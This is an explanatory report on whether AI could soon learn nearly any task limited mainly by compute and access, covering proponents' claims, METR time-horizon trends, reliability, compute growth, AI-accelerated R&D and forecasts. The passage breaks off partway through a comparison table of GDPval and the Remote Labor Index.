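# Whether AI could soon learn and do nearly any task, limited mainly by compute and access

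## What exactly is being claimed, and by whom?

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write text and code, answer questions in law or chemistry, and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job each. Several of the people who build these systems, along with some forecasters and commentators, now argue that within a few years AI could learn and perform nearly any task. They say the main remaining limits would be compute, meaning the computing power AI needs and the chips that supply it, and access, meaning the software, equipment, permissions and people through which a system can act.

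The best-known proponents run AI companies. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Elon Musk heads the company behind the Grok models. They know things about unreleased systems that outsiders do not, and they also have products to sell and capital to raise. Their statements differ a good deal in what they cover, so it helps to take the argument apart before comparing them. It has four premises:

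1. Recent trends continue for some years. Developers keep finding the money, chips and methods to improve each generation of models by about as much as the last.
2. The gains are general. Better results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, go along with better results in work that nobody can check so easily.
3. Systems can acquire new tasks quickly. Given instructions, a few examples or a chance to practise, a system picks up an unfamiliar task without waiting for its developer to build a new model.
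4. What then remains scarce is mainly compute and access.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If the trends continue but the gains stay within subjects where answers can be checked, AI will be extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming but still unable to run a purchasing department. If every new task takes months of fresh training, AI will spread through the economy one task at a time, only as fast as engineers can train it. And if slow experiments or missing knowledge are the main obstacle, more compute and access will not remove it.

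### How developers train a model and run it

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model typically predicts the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, and when the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of information about language and the world but is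 not yet very good at carrying out requests.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people prefer, or it may come from a verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. In Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that developers had become very good at training models on tasks they could measure, starting with mathematics and programming. A poem is much harder to grade, though he expects AI judges working from a rubric to widen the range of tasks that can be graded. Because some tasks are hard to grade, the claim that the gains are general needs evidence beyond the trend itself.

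A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends. Running the trained model to get output is called inference, which also takes compute, and takes more when the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training of the base model and from this extra compute during use. A model can also pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Because this does not change the weights, the model retains nothing from it unless software stores the material and feeds it back in later. "Learning a task" can therefore mean months of work by a developer or a few minutes of reading by the model, and the claim that AI could soon learn nearly any task depends on a good deal of the quicker kind of learning.

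An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. The loop can run for hours. The surrounding software, or harness, supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, and it matters a great deal in practice. Brockman told Kantrowitz that over the past couple of years the work had expanded beyond the model to include how it gets context, how it connects to the world and what actions it can take.

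An agent can be intelligent enough to do a task but lack the access it needs. To pay a company's suppliers, for example, it needs a login to the accounting system, the authority to approve a payment, and the terms of a discount that one manager agreed by email and never recorded anywhere else. It may also need to make a phone call, because one supplier can be reached only by telephone. A brilliant new employee without this access would be equally stuck. Brockman made a similar point about large firms, where he thinks developers have yet to work out how agents should hold credentials and how to keep a record of what they did.

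If compute and access are defined too broadly, the claim becomes true by definition. A program with unlimited compute could solve many problems by trying every possible answer, and a system with unlimited access could "do" anything by hiring somebody who already can. For the claim to be testable, proponents have to mean the compute that the world could plausibly build in the next few years, and the access that people would plausibly grant or a system could plausibly obtain. Under those definitions, the weeks that a cell culture takes to grow count against the fourth premise, as do facts that nobody has discovered yet.

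### Three meanings of "can do"

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds at a programming task once in 200 attempts, that each attempt costs $5 in compute, and that an automatic test identifies the success. Completing the task therefore costs $1,000 on average. If a freelancer charges $400, the agent can do the task with enough resources, but hiring the freelancer is cheaper. If the cost per attempt falls to $0.50, the average drops to $100, and the agent can do the task at a price worth paying. The client still might not use it, because they may not know it can do the task, may not want to share the code, or may already have a contract with the freelancer.

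Arguments about AI often shift between these meanings. A record test score is evidence about what a system can do with enough resources, while figures on users and revenue concern what people have it do. Brockman sees an "overhang" between what current models could do and what people ask of them, and he expects a massive economic shift even if progress stopped. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, write that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. These views can both be true. Low use of AI in a trade might mean that the trade is slow to change or that the systems are worse at its work than their scores suggest, and usage figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

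### The versions, from weaker to stronger

Brockman sets the lowest bar for performance. He told Kantrowitz that within a couple of years AI would be able to do "almost any intellectual task" that a person does with a computer, while remaining jagged, meaning superhuman at some things and weak at others that people find simple. He emphasizes compute more than the others do. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output of large ones*, also from April 2026, reports his view that how much a computer can do for someone ultimately depends on the computing power available. The Decoder adds that the user must also be able to pay for it. At a mid-2026 conference, covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he said that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. He said this was already a constraint with perhaps 10 to 20 million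 people using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

This is almost entirely a statement of the fourth premise, and it takes the other three for granted. It comes from OpenAI, which was buying compute on an enormous scale and had an interest in persuading investors that all of it would be used. The emphasis on compute is older than that spending, though. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argued earlier that compute explains progress in AI better than the availability of data does.

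Musk predicts a much higher level of performance than Brockman does, across a similar range of work. On 31 August 2026, he replied to a suggestion by Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, that AI agents might now be able to exploit serious security flaws on their own. Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level", according to *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026). This excludes nursing, building, cooking, repair and most laboratory bench work. Musk did not mention cost.

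A few weeks later he seemed to drop the exclusion. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* quotes him as saying that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or perhaps 2028. He was answering a post about physics, chemistry, biology and archaeology, which all involve some physical work. The newspaper notes that "beat" could mean several things, and his reply does not specify which.

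*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the fullest description of such a system, which Amodei calls "powerful AI". Writing in October 2024, he thought it could come as soon as 2026 or take much longer. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and would use them more skilfully than the most capable humans. It would work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary. It would have no body, but could control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

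In the rest of the description, Amodei says the computing resources used to train the model could later run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated jobs or divide up a single one. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He acknowledges in the same definition that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back, so he does not treat compute and access as the only limits.

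Amodei has returned to the subject several times in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January, he repeated the definition and wrote that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continues, which he called uncertain. To the objection that AI would have no hands, he replied that it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars and speed up the development of robots, and that people already do plenty of things on behalf of someone they have never met. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between more compute and better performance, held for another year or two.

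By the autumn, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that risk prevention needed time to catch up. In November he described AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His call for a slower pace counts against the suspicion that he is merely advertising, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right.

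The strongest version of the claim includes physical work. AI would learn to handle objects in kitchens, on building sites and in hospital wards about as well as people do. This goes further than directing a robot through a computer, as in Amodei's description, which gives a system only the dexterity the robot already has. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) gives a reason to take the stronger claim seriously. It argues that AI has gained new skills rapidly over the past few years, and that the simplest extrapolation is that it will keep doing so. The post concedes that AI might instead only improve at what it already does, as many people assume. But AI exercises most of these skills through a screen, so extrapolating to plumbing is a bigger leap than extrapolating to another kind of office work.

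### AGI and superintelligence

Many people would call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the term has no settled meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei dislikes the term and avoids it. In April 2026, Kantrowitz told Brockman that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, believed AGI had already arrived. Brockman replied that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way there by his own definition. He added that where to draw the line was more a matter of feel than of science.

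Most definitions of AGI specify only a level of ability. The claim at issue adds that systems learn new tasks quickly and are limited mainly by compute and access. A system that outperformed people at most paid work, but only after its developer had trained it separately for each occupation, might therefore satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter but would not meet the third premise.

Superintelligence usually means more than the ability to do nearly any task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the word, applied it to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Ordinary professional competence at nearly any task would satisfy the claim, although Musk and Amodei both go further. People use this term loosely too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030,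 meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Musk distinguishes two thresholds. The Free Press Journal reports that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2027 at the latest, and AI beyond the collective intelligence of humanity within five years after that.

### Who disagrees

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers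 large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's September 2026 article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

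## Do current trends point to AI that can do nearly any task within a few years?

Amodei's prediction that AI will be better than people at essentially everything depends on an exponential trend continuing. The trend forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has grown from a few minutes to more than a working day. At the same rate it would reach a month of work in 2027 or 2028, and a year between 2028 and 2030. But these are mostly programming tasks, and AI only has to succeed at them half the time, so the trend supports a narrower forecast than Amodei's.

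### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR measures a task's difficulty by paying experienced professionals to do it as fast as they can and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six runs at the same task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

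A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and somebody who already knew it would often need much less time. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in 16 hours. METR also doesn't count a string of short jobs as a long task, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

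GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set, called Time Horizon 1.1, on which GPT-5 scored about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because it was running out of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

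Estimates of how fast the horizon is doubling depend on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. On the larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It then corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead settled on estimates of 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the recent doubling time, compared with a longer-run average of seven months.

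Uncertainty in the human times affects these rates less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for this uncertainty, including for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

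METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse when a task called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

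### Extending the line

A 16-hour horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7.0 times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours). If it doubles every four months from March 2026, it reaches a month in about spring 2027 and a year in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches them in early 2028 and spring 2030.

The forecast dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four shifts the date for year-long tasks by 21 months. If the true horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 32 hours, which METR's tasks could not have shown, every date would be one doubling time earlier. Even an error by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would move the dates by only five to eight months.

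The growth so far doesn't rule out a later plateau at, say, tasks that take a month of work. METR defends its exponential curve on the grounds that it fit the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that growth showed no sign of slowing. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

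There are also reasons to expect the pace to change. A forum post titled *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which developers gave little compute at first. They could increase that amount very quickly while it was a small share of total compute, but once the share is sizeable, it can't grow much faster than the total. The post therefore predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results don't show such a slowdown, at least on tasks that a program can check. AI could instead make the curve steeper by speeding up AI research.

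It is also unclear whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may have come from crossing this easier range. Recent models are well past it, and above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so Fithian's result casts less doubt on the past year's growth. Little is known about whether this relationship holds for tasks that take months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size,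 as degrees Celsius do, so words like "exponential" describe the measure and not necessarily the ability.

Even forecasters who relied on METR's measure are unsure what would follow if the time horizon reached a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know what horizon would allow an AI company to do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier lowered his own requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

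AI is also unusually good at programming. METR found similar exponential trends in some other kinds of work but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in a field is a hundred times shorter than in programming and improves at the same rate, it needs another 6.6 doublings to reach the same horizon. That would take a little over two years at the fast rate and nearly four at the slow one, so even if every trend held, AI would not be able to do nearly any task until well after the programming milestone.

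### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few companies would let an agent pay their suppliers if it got half the payments wrong. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success rates, but not for 99%, because measuring that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires an assumption about how agents fail.

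In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with length again measured in human time. Its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon, so its chance on a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h). Under this model, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

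METR's data can test only the 80% prediction. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, whereas METR measured 25, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing a measured 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Ord's formula somewhat overestimates the 80% horizon in both cases. For GPT-5's 99% horizon, the formula gives two minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two measured points, gives about half a minute. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but both imply that a model can have an impressive 50% horizon while reliably completing only very short tasks.

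Requiring a higher success rate makes the dates later. The table starts from March 2026 and assumes that horizons double equally fast at every success rate, which METR considers likely because its trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar.

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Month of work, doubling every 4 months | Month of work, every 7 months | Year of work, every 4 months | Year of work, every 7 months |
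|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | spring 2027 | early 2028 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 80% | 4 hours | start of 2028 | spring 2029 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 99% (Ord's model) | 14 minutes | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 | mid-2030 | late 2033 |

On these assumptions, AI that can do a year's work with 99% reliability would arrive two to four years later than AI that can do it with 50% reliability.

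Average success rates also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it could reliably do would get far more reliable work from it than the average suggests, but retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails. For AI to do nearly any task, that last group has to almost disappear, and a rising average doesn't guarantee that it will.

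### Broader scores and the compute behind them

Epoch AI publishes a wider measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale. In the September 2026 figures, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, scored 167, a gain of roughly 16 points a year. GPT-4 had scored about 126.

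Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, each five-point gain on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the recent trend in METR's data. This match supports the arithmetic but is weaker evidence of general progress, because both measures favour work that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

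Within those subjects, progress has been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43 in the meantime. Like METR's original tasks, the benchmark can no longer help forecasters measure further improvement, because models already get almost everything right.

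These scores rest on growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, breaks this growth into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies invest about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computing. The product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow about a thousandfold in three years if nothing major gets in the way.

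The estimate is rough. Some research puts the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would double the total. But investment can't grow 2.5-fold every year forever. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, so progress would continue more slowly.

How much ability this compute will produce is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues set out two cases. In one, each further step in ability takes a constant multiple of the compute the last one took, so exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. In the other, ability grows in proportion to compute, so it grows exponentially too. Horizons that double every four months increase eightfold a year, which looks closer to the second case. If they double every seven months, they increase a little over threefold a year. But nobody knows what a unit of ability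 is, so the same record can fit either case.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the research. Anthropic let METR's staff look for signs of this inside the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the staff cautioned that the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

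Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), rising from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, METR's figures imply that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate.

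This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year as a threshold for stronger precautions. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached that threshold. METR's central estimate for October is roughly at the threshold. The two judgements are two months apart, and METR's range is wide enough to include Anthropic's.

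The estimate should be treated with caution for several reasons. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only if one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust.

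Naam also notes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this period, which would make its curve steeper even if progress at the frontier hadn't sped up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's claim about training compute doesn't fully rebut their finding, since a laboratory also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

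OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the 50% horizon on real research tasks is perhaps two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model from the spring. Results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

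The gap is wider at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates that, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The usual conversion from capability scores gives task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of this difference comes from how people estimate task lengths. METR times people who are new to a problem, and an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a factor of ten would still leave the usual estimate about three times as long as Naam's.

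Naam adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. By October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. AI seems to be starting to succeed at longer tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on short ones. People may also have changed which tasks they delegate, which makes any trend in these figures less certain.

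Other figures from the companies are even less informative about the pace of progress. In August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI (2026), but this measures effort, not results. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Faster coding also may not speed up research by the same amount, because a programmer who finishes the code in an hour may still have to wait three days for the experiment.

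Even a real speed-up in AI research would not necessarily sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had assumed. They only slightly change his view of the second, because compute for experiments might still become the bottleneck later. In his view, a doubling of the pace rules out the most pessimistic claims about that bottleneck, but a self-sustaining explosion is "far from inevitable". METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

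### When do forecasters expect it?

The METR report sharply changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They estimate a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

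Simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, while the group's fuller model gave a median of February 2027 when they included only the runs that matched the speed-up they inferred from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had given such a fast pace a chance of under 4%. The group were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but their forecast could easily move back, because it shifted by years on the basis of one report with most of its key evidence redacted.

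Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, also from November, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Other forecasts are much later, partly because they concern something harder. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" but October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, be able to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked separately when machines could take over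 every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will reach its white-collar milestone before 2028, even though that milestone is, if anything, more demanding, since it requires AI to beat the very best human experts. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's report, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest they are substantially underestimating progress. Correcting for that might bring the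 2050 median forward by several years, but the gap between the two forecasts is more than two decades. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about whether AI's success in programming and mathematics will carry over to everything else.

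## Does progress on measured tasks carry over to work in general?

The simplest reason to expect AI's success in programming and mathematics to carry over to other work is that AI has already gained many skills it used to lack. Language models first wrote working code in 2021, but only short snippets that a person had to check. They have written programs on their own only since 2025. In 2021 they got simple arithmetic wrong, and by 2026 they were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Most of what people now use AI for is work it could not do in 2021.

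This is a good argument against treating AI's skills as a fixed list, but it doesn't show which skills will come next or how soon. For the claim to hold, nearly all of them must arrive within a few years. The examples were also picked in hindsight from the skills that arrived, and someone could as easily list those that stayed weak. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space, and recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Most of the skills that arrived fastest have plenty of written examples to learn from and answers that a computer can check. Neither seems necessary, since AI also learned to produce photorealistic images, but both are common in programming and rare in work such as managing a hospital ward.

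A fairer test would choose the tasks for some reason other than AI's success at them, and then follow the scores.

### Do different skills improve together?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon measure from METR's own tasks to existing benchmarks. METR combined models' public scores with estimates of how long people need for the same questions. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks. METR warns that the individual results are noisy.

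By March 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put them around two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at a doubling time of four months.

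METR found no field where progress had stalled, which supports the view that AI is improving broadly. But the fields it compared may be unusually favourable to AI progress. A benchmark has to be cheap to run and score, which also makes its tasks easy to train on, and METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

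Models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement is unavoidable because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task. Two benchmarks that both include old and new models will therefore tend to agree even if they have little else in common.

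Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Models may have an underlying general ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Alternatively, the skills may be separate, and developers might work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both explanations predict nearly the same scores.

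The analysis found a little evidence for separate skills. Models that scored high on a second, much smaller dimension were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top scorers were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and that work had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. But the second dimension was only borderline significant, and this kind of analysis is sensitive to which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two studies from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three separate abilities and Ilic found a single general one.

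Forecasts depend partly on whether AI has one general ability or many separate skills. If it has one general ability, progress in programming will bring progress in purchasing and law. If the skills are separate, AI can still become broadly capable, but developers have to find data and pay for training in each field, and AI will stay broadly capable only while they can fund this.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

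Two newer benchmarks come closer to the fairer test because their designers started from paid work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. For the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, collected projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company.

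| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240, from 23 categories of freelance work |
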